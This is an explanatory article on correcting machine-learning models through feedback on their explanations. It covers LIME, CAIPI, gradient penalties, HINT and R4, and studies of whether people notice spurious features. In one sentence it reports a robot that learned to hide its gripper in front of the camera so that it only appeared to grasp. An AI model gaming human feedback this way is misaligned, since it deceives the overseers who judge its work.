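# Correcting neural networks through their explanations: what people convey and how to measure it

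## How explanation-based feedback works

Explanation-based feedback is information that a person gives in response to a machine-learning model's explanation and that developers use to change the model. The model might sort email, classify chest X-rays or decide loan applications. Beside a prediction, the software shows what influenced it most, such as certain words, a patch of the image or a few past cases. A person who knows the subject may see that one of these reasons is bad and object to it. A correction is the part of the person's response that specifies how the explanation should differ, such as a struck-out word or a moved box.

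The approach joins two long-separate lines of research: explainable AI, which builds tools for showing why a model produced an output, and interactive machine learning, which lets people steer a model while it learns. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) name explanatory debugging, developed by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, as the first framework to join them explicitly. Its prototype, EluciDebug, showed people which words a program was using to separate their work and personal email, and let them turn each word's weight up or down. The program was simple enough to show people the model's actual weights. A neural network's behaviour depends on up to billions of numbers that nobody can read in this way, so the explanation becomes an approximation, and someone has to translate the correction into a change in the network.

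### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Machine-learning researchers use the word "bug" more loosely than in ordinary software, where it means a mistake in the code. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey of work on language-processing models, defines a bug as a defect in training or prediction that makes the model err or rely on an association that causes errors. Examples include wrong labels in the training data and spurious features, which are input features that correlate with the label in the training data but are not a valid reason for it. Most of the studies in the survey dealt with some kind of spurious feature.

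A common example uses 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups of the 1990s, to train a classifier (a model that assigns items to categories) to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The messages still include their headers. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) found that the header word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and that 99% of those came from the atheism group. In *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, an episode of the podcast Data Skeptic, Marco Tulio Ribeiro said that the name Keith appears in 12% of the atheism messages because of one frequent contributor, and that nobody called Keith posted to the Christianity group. The name is therefore close to proof that a message in this dataset is about atheism, but it is useless for classifying messages from elsewhere.

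Developers normally check a classifier on a test set, examples that were kept out of training but usually come from the same collection. Here, the test set contained the same headers and the name Keith, so a classifier that depended on them could score well. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier that was right on 94.0% of the test messages. They then gathered 819 web pages for each class from outside the newsgroups, and on those it was right 57.3% of the time, when guessing would get about 50%. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of the suspect features by hand, did worse on the test set (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%). Choosing between the two by test accuracy would therefore have favored the one that did worse on messages from outside the collection.

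Explanations can expose this kind of fault, at least when it is blatant. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, eight correct, to 27 graduate students and professors who worked with machine learning. Ten of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After seeing which parts of each image had driven the prediction, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. Because the same people answered both times, a second look at the photographs may have helped a little, but hardly enough to explain the whole change.

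### Explain, collect feedback, update

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe the method as a workflow of three steps. First, software produces explanations that may reveal bugs. Next, people inspect the explanations and respond. Finally, developers, or a routine they have written, use the responses to update the model by adjusting its parameters, changing its training data or altering how it trains. The steps can run once or many times. Repetition lets people fix major faults first and minor ones later, but fixes that each improve a single prediction can together make the model worse.

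The newsgroup classifier went through all three steps in 2016, and the experiment remains the easiest way to see the loop at work. Its explanations came from LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. To explain one prediction, LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with different words missing, runs the classifier on every copy, and records how the output moves. It then fits a small linear model, in effect a list of words with weights, that imitates the classifier on those copies. For text the fit minimises

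Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where f(z) is the classifier's output for an altered copy z, g(z′) is the small model's estimate from the words still present, and π(z) is a factor that shrinks as the copy departs from the original message. A cap on the number of words keeps the list short enough to read. The result is an attribution, an explanation that scores parts of the input by their influence on the prediction.

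The rest of the process depends on the list's faithfulness, which is how closely it reflects what the model actually computes. If the list shows "Posting" but the classifier is using something else, striking out "Posting" fixes nothing. Ribeiro and colleagues tested faithfulness on two simple kinds of classifier, restricted to at most ten features per prediction so that they knew which features mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of them. Large networks can't be checked this way because we don't know in advance which features matter. Some behaviour also can't be expressed in this format. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", no selection of highlighted patches will show why, and a person who can only mark patches cannot object.

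For the feedback step, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but were not machine-learning experts. Each saw ten messages, with ten weighted words per message, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. In the interface shown in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), a shorter demonstration paper with the same title, clicking a word strikes it out in red.

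To update the classifier, the researchers deleted the marked words from the data and trained it again. Ten workers produced ten new classifiers in the first round. Five people then marked words for each of those, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250. The workers never saw the outside web pages or knew they existed.

Accuracy on those pages rose from 57% to 74%, higher than with the researchers' own hand-cleaned version. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds took just under 11 minutes. Workers removed 157 words per path through the three rounds when the messages they saw were picked at random. They removed about 200, and ended with better classifiers, when a procedure chose messages whose explanations together covered as many of the influential words as possible. When the first worker in a path chose badly, later workers tended to make up for it.

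It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the explanations, because the experiment had no group that struck out words after reading the plain messages. Asking people for irrelevant words might have been enough without the explanations. An earlier study by Groce and colleagues makes this less likely, since its participants looked through many of a classifier's mistakes on the same dataset without noticing what was wrong with it. The bug was also easy to fix, since a few lines of code will remove email headers. In a 2020 tutorial that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite, Himabindu Lakkaraju, Julius Adebayo and Sameer Singh (the second author of the LIME paper) complained that evaluations in this field often use faults of this sort. The classifier was a support vector machine working from word counts, an older and much smaller kind of model than a neural network. The result is ten years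 old and best read as a proof that the loop can work.

### What a person can see, and what they can say back

Striking out words is one kind of correction among several, and the kind on offer depends heavily on the kind of explanation. Teso and colleagues distinguish explanations by input attributions, by training examples, by rules and by concepts, and illustrate them with a loan request. Reasons written in ordinary sentences make a fifth kind. For an applicant whom a bank's model has turned down, they might look like this:

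| Kind of explanation | What the person sees | What the person can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | Age and salary weighed most in the decision | Age should not count; salary should count for more |
| Influential training examples | Two past applicants whose records pushed the model towards refusal | One of them has the wrong label, or is not a comparable case |
| Rule | Refuse if salary is below a threshold and the job is temporary | Change the threshold, or supply a case that breaks the rule |
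| Concept | The model detected "unstable income" | The income is stable, or stability should not matter here |
| Written reason | "The applicant has changed jobs too often" | A rewritten sentence |

A concept here is a property with a human name that lies between the raw input and the final decision. Written reasons allow the richest answers, because a sentence can state how two things combine. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an experiment by Yao and colleagues on detecting hate speech, in which people explained how they would reason about the model's failures. One answer was that the word "dumb" and a hateful word directly after it should both count for more, a relation that a list of struck-out words could not express. However, contributors needed more expertise to give feedback this way. A language model can also write its own reasons, but fluent reasons are not necessarily faithful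 to how the model made its decision.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, as LIME's word lists do. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, for example through a set of rules or a display of the patterns a network has learned to detect. People find local explanations easier to understand, but a model makes many predictions and nobody will read an explanation for each, which is why the choice of messages made such a difference in the newsgroup experiment. A global explanation avoids this problem but is often too coarse to show a fault that appears only occasionally. Most of the 15 studies in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's survey used local explanations.

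How widely a correction applies also matters. The workers in 2016 judged a word in the messages in front of them, and the researchers then deleted it from every message in the training data. That does no harm for "Posting", but a word such as "not" may push a film review towards "positive" in "not bad" and towards "negative" in "not good". Someone who objects to "not" in one review has not judged its use in the other.

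### Whose knowledge it is

Developers, domain experts and end users commonly give this feedback. Developers know how the data was collected and what a model is likely to exploit, so they will be suspicious if an explanation highlights a stray header word. They seldom know enough medicine to judge whether a classifier of patient records is using the right symptom, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that they may bring in doctors to do this. End users know things the other two groups don't. If an email program suggests folders and explains its suggestions, only the mailbox's owner can say that a certain colleague usually writes about baseball.

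For some tasks, people may not have the knowledge that the feedback is meant to collect. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite identifying the author of a text and spotting fake reviews as examples. Lay people are generally poor at both, so if asked which words should matter, they would be guessing.

Two other kinds of feedback are more familiar and require less of people. One is labelling, in which a person supplies the right answer for an item. Active learning is an efficient form of labelling in which the model picks the items whose labels would help it most, but the labeller usually doesn't see the model's reasons. In Teso and colleagues' example of the baseball email, a user can tell the program that the message is personal and not work, but the program must then work out which words made it so, whereas a correction names the words. The difference is greatest when the prediction is already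 right. If the newsgroup classifier correctly files a message under atheism, but does so because Keith signed it, a labeller will confirm the label without correcting the classifier's reliance on his name.

Ratings leave out even more. Someone who gives a recommended film two stars reports disliking it, but not whether the problem was the genre, the actor or the length. Ratings can also reward the wrong behaviour. In 2017 researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by having people judge its behaviour, and it learned to place its gripper between the object and the camera, where it only appeared to be grasping.

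A correction conveys more than a label or a rating does, provided it reaches the model intact. The newsgroup experiment measured the workers' clicks and the classifier's final accuracy, but little in between. Workers removed roughly 200 words, of which 174 were chosen by at least half of the workers and 68 by all of them. They largely agreed, but they may still have been wrong about some words, since average accuracy can rise despite many mistaken removals. Deleting a bad reason also doesn't ensure that a good one replaces it. Ribeiro and colleagues found that even with the headers gone, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters. Someone who removes "Posting" knows more generally that the mechanics of email have no bearing on religious belief. Does the model learn this too, and how could one tell?

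## How a correction changes a neural network

The newsgroup classifier worked from word counts, so removing "Posting" from the data removed it from the model. A feature can't be deleted so simply from a neural network that reads images, because each pixel passes through layers of adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which help to process every input. Training sets the parameters gradually. An optimiser measures the network's error on labelled examples as a single number, the loss, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. A person's correction can change either the examples or the loss, and most of the methods that Teso and colleagues list work in one of these ways. A few methods let people intervene more directly, by overwriting a concept's value in networks built around named concepts or, in the FIND system, by switching off features that a network has learned.

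### Adding examples

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso and Kersting (2019) applied corrections by changing the training examples. They proposed explanatory interactive learning (XIL), a form of the explain-and-update loop in which the software also picks the items. Their version, CAIPI, gets its explanations from LIME.

In CAIPI, the person does nothing if the prediction and the explanation are both right, and supplies only the right label if the prediction is wrong. If the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts of the item that should not have counted. For each marked part, the software makes c copies of the item, replaces that part with something else, such as a random value or the value from another example of the same class, and keeps the label. Three marked words with c = 5 add 15 examples to the training data, and the model then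 trains again on the enlarged set.

A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose it scores items as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where only x₁ is a valid reason, and two copies of an item have the same x₁ but have x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 5. Their scores differ by 5w₂, so they are equal only if w₂ is zero and the classifier doesn't use x₂. In practice, the classifier only needs to put both copies on the correct side of its boundary, and a few copies may shrink w₂ without making it zero.

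Teso and Kersting tried the idea on a neural network with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They put a 4-by-4-pixel patch in a random corner of every picture. The shade of the patch depended on the class in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without corrections, the network got 98% of the training pictures right but only 48% of the test pictures. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised test accuracy to 82%, and adding five copies raised it to 86%.

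With CAIPI, the person doesn't have to know what the right reason is, but the label must stay true whatever replaces the marked part. That is a safe assumption for a patch in the corner of an image or an email header. But if someone strikes out the "not" of "not bad" in a film review, one of the copies may read "very bad" and still carry the label "positive". This mistake could not occur in the clothing experiment, because a program supplied the corrections and always marked exactly the right pixels. Teso and Kersting suggest giving the copies less weight when non-experts make the corrections, but they did not test this.

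### Adding a penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had earlier changed the loss instead. Their method needs an explanation for each masked example at every step of training. LIME was too slow, taking about 1.5 seconds to explain the classification of one handwritten digit, so they used the input gradient, which took less than a ten-thousandth of a second to compute. The input gradient measures how much the output would change if a given pixel or word count changed slightly.

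The person's correction becomes a mask A, a grid of zeros and ones in which A = 1 marks a feature as irrelevant to a particular example. The loss is

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

where n runs over examples, k over classes and d over features. The first term is the ordinary classification loss, which compares the correct label y with the predicted probability ŷ. The second takes the gradient of the summed log probabilities for each feature, squares it, and counts it only where the mask is 1. The third, known as weight decay, keeps the parameters θ small. Without any masks the second term vanishes and training goes on as usual, so people can mask as many or as few examples as they like.

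Ross and colleagues decided against also requiring large gradients for relevant features. Nobody knows how large those gradients should be, and in many models they should be small for items far from the boundary between classes.

A classifier with two inputs is enough to see the penalty at work. Say it estimates the probability p of pneumonia from a chest X-ray, where x₁ measures a shadow on the lung and x₂ records a hospital's tag in the corner:

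p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The two classes have log probabilities log p and log(1 − p). Their derivatives with respect to feature d are (1 − p)w_d and −p·w_d, which add up to (1 − 2p)w_d. Let p be 0.9 and both weights 2. If a radiologist masks the tag, the penalty before multiplying by λ₁ is

((1 − 2 × 0.9) × 2)² = (−1.6)² = 2.56

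Halving w₂ while p stays the same would cut the penalty to 0.64, and setting w₂ to zero would remove it. Now suppose the radiologist masks the shadow by mistake. The shadow's weight is also 2, so the penalty is again 2.56. Training then pushes down the weight of this valid feature as hard as it would have pushed down the tag's, because the formula has no term for whether the masked feature is valid.

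Ross and colleagues chose a penalty instead of deleting the masked features because they knew that masks might be imprecise. If the shadow is the only good clue, the classification loss rises as w₁ falls, which limits the damage. But if the tag predicts pneumonia equally well in the training data, the network can rely on the tag instead without becoming less accurate on that data.

One of their experiments comes close to showing this. They made small coloured images that followed two rules at once. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differed; in the other class, neither was true. The network consistently learned the corner rule, but when the researchers masked the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. Both rules classified the images equally well, so the mask alone determined which one the network used, and a mask based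 on a misunderstanding would have had the same effect. The switch took about 1,000 masked images, or 50 if every batch of training examples included some of them.

When p = 0.5, the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so a masked feature adds nothing to the penalty for that item, however large its weight. A two-class network can therefore lower the penalty by becoming less confident. For the same reason, if a feedback loop selects the items on which the model is least certain for people to review, the masks it collects will have the least effect at first.

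λ₁ also needs to be set with care. Accuracy on held-out data is a poor guide if those data contain the same tags, because a network that ignores the correction may score best. Ross and colleagues recommend making the classification loss and the penalty roughly equal in size. In the X-ray example the classification loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105, so λ₁ would be about 0.04. They found that being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but a much larger λ₁ left the network guessing at random.

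With accurate masks, the method worked well on their main test, a version of the MNIST handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. As in the later clothing experiment, the square's shade revealed the correct answer in training but was random in testing. Without masks, the network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. Masking the squares restored its accuracy to the ordinary level.

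### Rewarding a right reason

Both methods work by removing a network's reliance on particular features. The penalty of Ross and colleagues is zero for any network that ignores the masked region, including one that relies on a second, unnoticed artefact. If that artefact fits the labels as well as the valid features do, the labels can't rule the network out either. Masking therefore ensures that a network is right for a valid reason only if the masks cover every spurious feature that could predict the labels and the network can learn a valid one. The experiment with the grey squares met both conditions because the researchers had added the squares themselves. Tao and Shokri (2025) make this objection to the whole family of methods in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, and argue that pointing to the right evidence is much easier than listing every way a model might go wrong.

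Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, had already tried to reward right reasons in visual question answering, where a network answers questions about photographs. Such networks often rely on the wording of the question, and will answer "yellow" when asked the colour of green bananas. For about 6% of the data, the researchers had maps of the regions that people needed to see to answer the question. The maps came from an earlier study, in which participants sharpened parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question about it. These maps are not strictly corrections, since the participants never saw the network's explanations.

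HINT compares the regions of a photograph in pairs. If the human map and the network's gradients rank two regions in opposite orders, HINT adds the difference between the two gradients to the ordinary loss for wrong answers. Ranking avoids the difficulty that had deterred Ross and colleagues, because nobody has to specify how large the gradient of a relevant region should be. The method assumes that the network should use the regions people need.

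On a test set where the usual answers differ from those in training, HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%. Most of the gain came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 67%, while accuracy on questions with numerical answers fell slightly. The study had no control with scrambled maps, so part of the gain may have come from the extra term in the loss rather than from human knowledge. On new images, the rank correlation between the network's priorities and the human maps rose from −0.09 to 0.18, still far from the 1 that would mean identical rankings.

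A simpler version failed. Many of these networks compute attention weights, which control how much of each region reaches the later layers. The researchers trained these weights to match the human maps, but accuracy stayed at 39.4%. Even when the weights matched the maps, the later layers could still ignore the image. The weights were not a faithful explanation of the network's answers. When the researchers covered regions to see which ones changed the answer, the results had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with the attention weights, against 0.48 with the gradients.

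Tao and Shokri also worry that, in all these losses, the term for right answers and the term for right reasons can pull the parameters in opposite directions and partly cancel out. Their method alternates between the two goals. It first trains the whole network on the labels. Then it blacks out everything in the image except the region an expert has highlighted, and compares the features the network extracts from this version with those from the full image. An added layer learns to make the full image's features resemble those of the highlighted region, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

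They tested their method on small training sets. One task was to separate two bird species that differ mainly in beak size, and the explanations highlighted the beak. With 60 training photographs, networks trained on labels alone averaged 68%, networks trained with the penalty of Ross and colleagues 75%, and networks trained with their own method 86%. On drawings of foxes and cats, networks reached 80% with 100 explained examples, but needed between 500 and 1,000 examples with labels alone. At their quoted prices of 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a highlighted box, 100 drawings with both would cost $4.80, and 1,000 with only labels would cost $12.

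Rewarding a network for using the right reason did not stop it from also using a wrong one, however. When Tao and Shokri added a small square to the fox and cat drawings, in a different position for each animal, their networks' accuracy on clean drawings fell from 90% to 73%, even with 1,000 training examples. That was still higher than the 61% with the gradient penalty and the 60% with labels alone. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot make a network use only the right reasons. The networks had only two or three convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns), so the methods might rank differently on larger ones.

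The better route depends partly on what the person knows. Tao and Shokri say that if people can name the spurious feature, it is simpler to remove it from the data and train again. If they know the valid evidence, they can highlight it. Ross and colleagues also offer a procedure for people who can do neither in advance. It trains a network, masks whatever that network used most, trains another, and repeats. An expert then picks the network with the most sensible reasons. On the digits with grey squares, a single repetition restored normal accuracy without a human mask, although some later networks went back to using the squares.

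### Diseased leaves and a suspicious 99%

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) studied a case where the experts knew a wrong reason but could not fully specify a right one. They wanted a network to detect leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. They cut discs from healthy leaves and from leaves they had sprayed with spores, laid the discs on agar (a nutrient gel), and recorded them with a hyperspectral camera, which captures many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. Of the 2,410 samples, 504 were healthy. Only about half of the infected discs had visible spots, and even an expert could not be sure what a valid explanation for an early infection would look like.

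The network was 99% accurate, which seemed too good for such a hard task. The researchers inspected it with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients in a late layer to draw a heat map over the image. For infected discs, the map highlighted the agar, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently, so the network had found a real difference, but one that was no use for diagnosing plants in a field.

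A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason. The researchers turned this one judgement into a mask for every image, with 1 on the background and 0 on the leaf. They then retrained the network with Ross and colleagues' penalty, applied to the late layer that Grad-CAM uses. They call the interaction simulated because the biologist did not correct the images one by one.

All the samples lay on agar, so there was no clean test set. As a substitute, the researchers replaced the background of the test images with an average value.

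| Test images | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperspectral, original background | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the background average | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the whole-image average | 50% | 82% |
| Ordinary colour, original background | 89% | 87% |

These accuracies weight the healthy and infected classes equally, so guessing would give 50%. The gains on images with altered backgrounds are the most important evidence because they come from a separate test. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the heat maps, so we would expect the heat maps to improve. Accuracy presumably fell from 99% to 95% because the network could no longer use the agar as a clue.

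The biologist's judgement was just as correct for the ordinary colour images, but no penalty strength from 0.1 to 1,000 made the network trained on them ignore the background entirely. Schramowski and colleagues think that three colour channels carry too little information about the leaf tissue. Teso and Kersting had found something similar when they gave the two-rule colour puzzle to support vector machines. A standard one hardly responded to corrections, while a variant that favours rules with few features followed them. A correct mask can fail because the model has no good alternative rule to learn, or because it has one but doesn't tend to find it.

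The plant study also included an experiment on trust with 106 people recruited through Facebook and a student forum. They learned a simple rule for classifying tiny black-and-white images, then watched a supposed AI classify 30 of them, with its accuracy rising in three stages from 50% to 100%. One group saw no explanations, another saw explanations that came to match the correct rule, and a third saw explanations that came to match a wrong one. The group with wrong explanations ended with significantly less trust than either other group, and its trust did not rise significantly even as accuracy reached 100%. Overall trust was not significantly higher with correct explanations than with no explanations.

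An earlier questionnaire by Teso and Kersting, with 17 students, had a similar result. After seeing wrong explanations, 12% believed that the system had learned the right rule, compared with 35% when they saw no explanations and 65% when they saw correct ones. Participants in both studies already knew the rule and made no corrections. The results suggest that people care about wrong reasons when they can recognise them, but the biologist's situation is much harder.

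### Unstable gradients and mistaken people

Schramowski and colleagues say that XIL assumes faithful explanations and faithful feedback. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) address the first assumption in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*. An input gradient describes the network at one exact point, but the output can be flat there and steep a tiny step away. Training can therefore bring the penalty close to zero while the network still responds to the masked region in slightly different images.

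Their method, R4 (for "robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient anywhere in a neighbourhood of the example:

λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here m is the person's mask, ξ is a change of at most size ε, and ⊙ multiplies element by element, so that only masked features change and only their gradients count. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network, so the researchers approximate it. One version tries random changes and keeps the one that produces the largest gradients, and another searches step by step for changes that increase them, but both can miss the maximum. A certified version calculates an upper bound on the gradients, but it scales poorly to large networks.

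Ghitu and colleagues measured accuracy on the subgroup of test items where each model did worst, which is where reliance on a spurious feature tends to show:

| Training method | Digits with grey squares | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 22% | 52% | 53% |
| Gradient penalty at a single point | 85% | 63% | 65% |
| R4, random changes | 89% | 78% | 66% |
| R4, certified | 95% | 72% | 82% |

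Overall, they report 20% fewer misclassifications than the best earlier methods. They also report that R4 can effectively handle spurious features when only 20% of the training examples have masks. On the digits, the certified version's performance stayed almost the same as masks became scarcer, and collapsed only when there were none.

In a side experiment on the digits, Ghitu and colleagues found that when weight decay stayed fixed, the number of masks made almost no difference to the older penalties or to the step-by-step version of R4, but changing the weight decay made a large difference. They suspect that weight decay, which contains no human knowledge, was responsible for much of the success that others had credited to explanations, or was at least indispensable to it. Weight decay can't explain the original result of Ross and colleagues, who used the same small amount with and without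 masks. Still, a gain in accuracy after people have given corrections does not by itself show that the corrections caused it.

The "robust" in R4 refers to noise in the attributions, meaning gradients that swing when the input barely changes, not to mistakes by people. R4 uses the mask m as given, so if someone masks a valid feature, it will suppress that feature more thoroughly than the older penalty would. R4 also does not cover spurious features that nobody masked, and Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that a model that loses one spurious feature may rely more heavily on another.

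They did examine human error separately, by using software to move correct masks far away, shift them slightly, shrink them or enlarge them. Enlarging the masks did the most harm because they then covered valid features too, while shrinking them had little effect on R4. They conclude that mask quality matters more than quantity. Real mistakes may have different effects, since both the damage and the patches in the two datasets were artificial. But if the pattern holds, a radiologist who can't tell exactly where the hospital tag ends would do better to mark too little of the image than too much.

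## What has to go right for a correction to convey knowledge

The training methods described so far take a correction as given and make a network follow it. But a radiologist first has to work out the correction by looking at an explanation, judging it and finding a way to object.

A correction conveys knowledge if it changes the model in line with something true that the person knows and the training data did not already supply. The argument that corrections convey knowledge rests on six premises:

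1. The explanation is faithful, so the reason it shows is one that the model uses.
2. The person reads the explanation as its designers meant it.
3. The person notices that the reason is bad.
4. The person knows the right reason.
5. The interface lets the person express this knowledge.
6. The update changes the model in the way the person intended.

If each of the six premises held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in about 26% of cases. This figure slightly understates how often corrections are useful, since some are useful even when one premise fails.

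### Faults that are not in the model

A heat map might highlight the hospital tag on an X-ray even though the network never used the tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set up this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and for some networks they added a tag to the training images of one class. To find out which networks relied on the tag, they pasted it onto images that a network had put in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the tagged class. They classified a network as relying on the tag if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

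When the researchers gave tagged images to the normal networks, which ignored the tag, all four attribution methods they tried still tended to highlight it. The researchers scored each heat map by its visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 for a perfect match. On the dog photographs, gradient maps averaged 0.76 for networks that ignored the tag and 0.71 for networks that relied on it. On the hand X-rays, the networks that relied on the tag did score higher, as they should, averaging 0.65 compared with 0.56.

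The similarity score may exaggerate the problem. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, tested it on heat maps of pure noise, which scored 0.965 where ideal maps scored 1. In a different kind of test, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Heat maps from several methods, including guided backpropagation, barely changed, so they could not have reflected what the upper layers had learned. Heat maps from plain gradients changed more.

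Striking out a tag that the network wasn't using probably does little harm. Tags are still no evidence of disease, and training the network to ignore them may stop it from picking them up later. But people may then think the bug is fixed while the network goes on using something the heat map did not show. One precaution is to test a suspected reason before correcting it, as Adebayo and colleagues did by pasting in the tag, though something like bone texture is much harder to add or remove.

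### Reading too much into an explanation

Even a faithful explanation can mislead people who think it shows more than it does. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied this with a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation listed how much each feature had raised or lowered an applicant's score. Another, an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, was a curve showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

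The researchers first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. All nine could say which features in the list had mattered most, and whether each had raised or lowered the score. But four also used the list to infer how changing a feature would affect the score. One said of three features with negative contributions that "their values were low and we need to increase them". This doesn't follow from the list, because a feature that lowers the score at its present value may lower it even more at a higher one. Someone who makes this mistake could end up correcting a fault that the model doesn't have. Seeing that the number of loans lowered an applicant's score, for instance, they might conclude that the model gives people higher scores for taking out more loans, and object.

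In an online experiment with 316 people, each participant answered ten questions about two applicants. The explanation contained the answer to four of them. For the other six, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants who had only the explanation and a brief note about it got 67.6% of the answerable questions right with the list and recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. With the curves, they recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable questions.

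Other participants had first practised with a chat system, the Explanation Navigator, which told them when an explanation couldn't answer a question, said why, and showed them one that could. They then took the test without the system and recognised 65.7% of the unanswerable questions with the list and 60.6% with the curves. A version that only pointed out the limits helped less (49.7% and 34.3%). Participants also did better on the answerable questions, which suggests they hadn't simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. So training can reduce misreading, but participants still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. Extra explanations alone didn't seem to help. When the interviewees saw three kinds side by side, they often settled on one they liked and used it to answer everything.

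People can make a similar mistake with heat maps, which show where the evidence is but not what it is. If a network labels a photograph of a house "wealthy neighbourhood" and the heat map covers a red sports car in the drive, the network might be responding to the colour red, to any car, or only to sports cars. All three properties occupy the same pixels, so the heat map could look the same in each case. One person may assume the reason is "sports car" and accept it, while another assumes it is "red" and objects. More pictures would help identify the reason. For example, if the network gives the same label when someone recolours the car blue, red is probably not the reason.

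### Noticing that a reason is bad

The explanations in the wolf and husky experiment made most people notice the snow. That bug was obvious, and later experiments were less encouraging. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sold dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated whether each classifier was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One classifier had learned from photographs in which every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a motorway for pugs.

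With two of the three attribution methods, the median rating was 2 for this faulty classifier and 4 for a sound one. With the third, integrated gradients, both medians were 3, and the faulty classifier had a slightly higher average (3.05 against 2.81). For each method, most participants said that the faulty classifier's heat maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants more firmly rejected a classifier trained on random labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but they based that judgement mainly on the wrong breed names rather than the heat maps.

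The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a warning would help. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told one group that a classifier might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw heat maps and some saw the most influential training examples. Others saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user has chosen and illustrated with sample images. A control group saw only predictions. The median ratings, on the same five-point scale, were:

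| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. The training examples lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. Only participants who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. But TCAV can only test a concept that someone has thought of, so it is of little use to a radiologist who doesn't already suspect the tag.

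Cardozo and colleagues replied that explanations often do contain the evidence, but in a form that people can't see. They used simple computer-drawn shapes, and for each artefact they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. On networks not used in its training, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples, where guessing would get 50%. It had an advantage over radiologists because it learned from many explanations labelled as coming from good or bad networks. Still, software of this kind could perhaps pick out suspicious explanations for people to judge.

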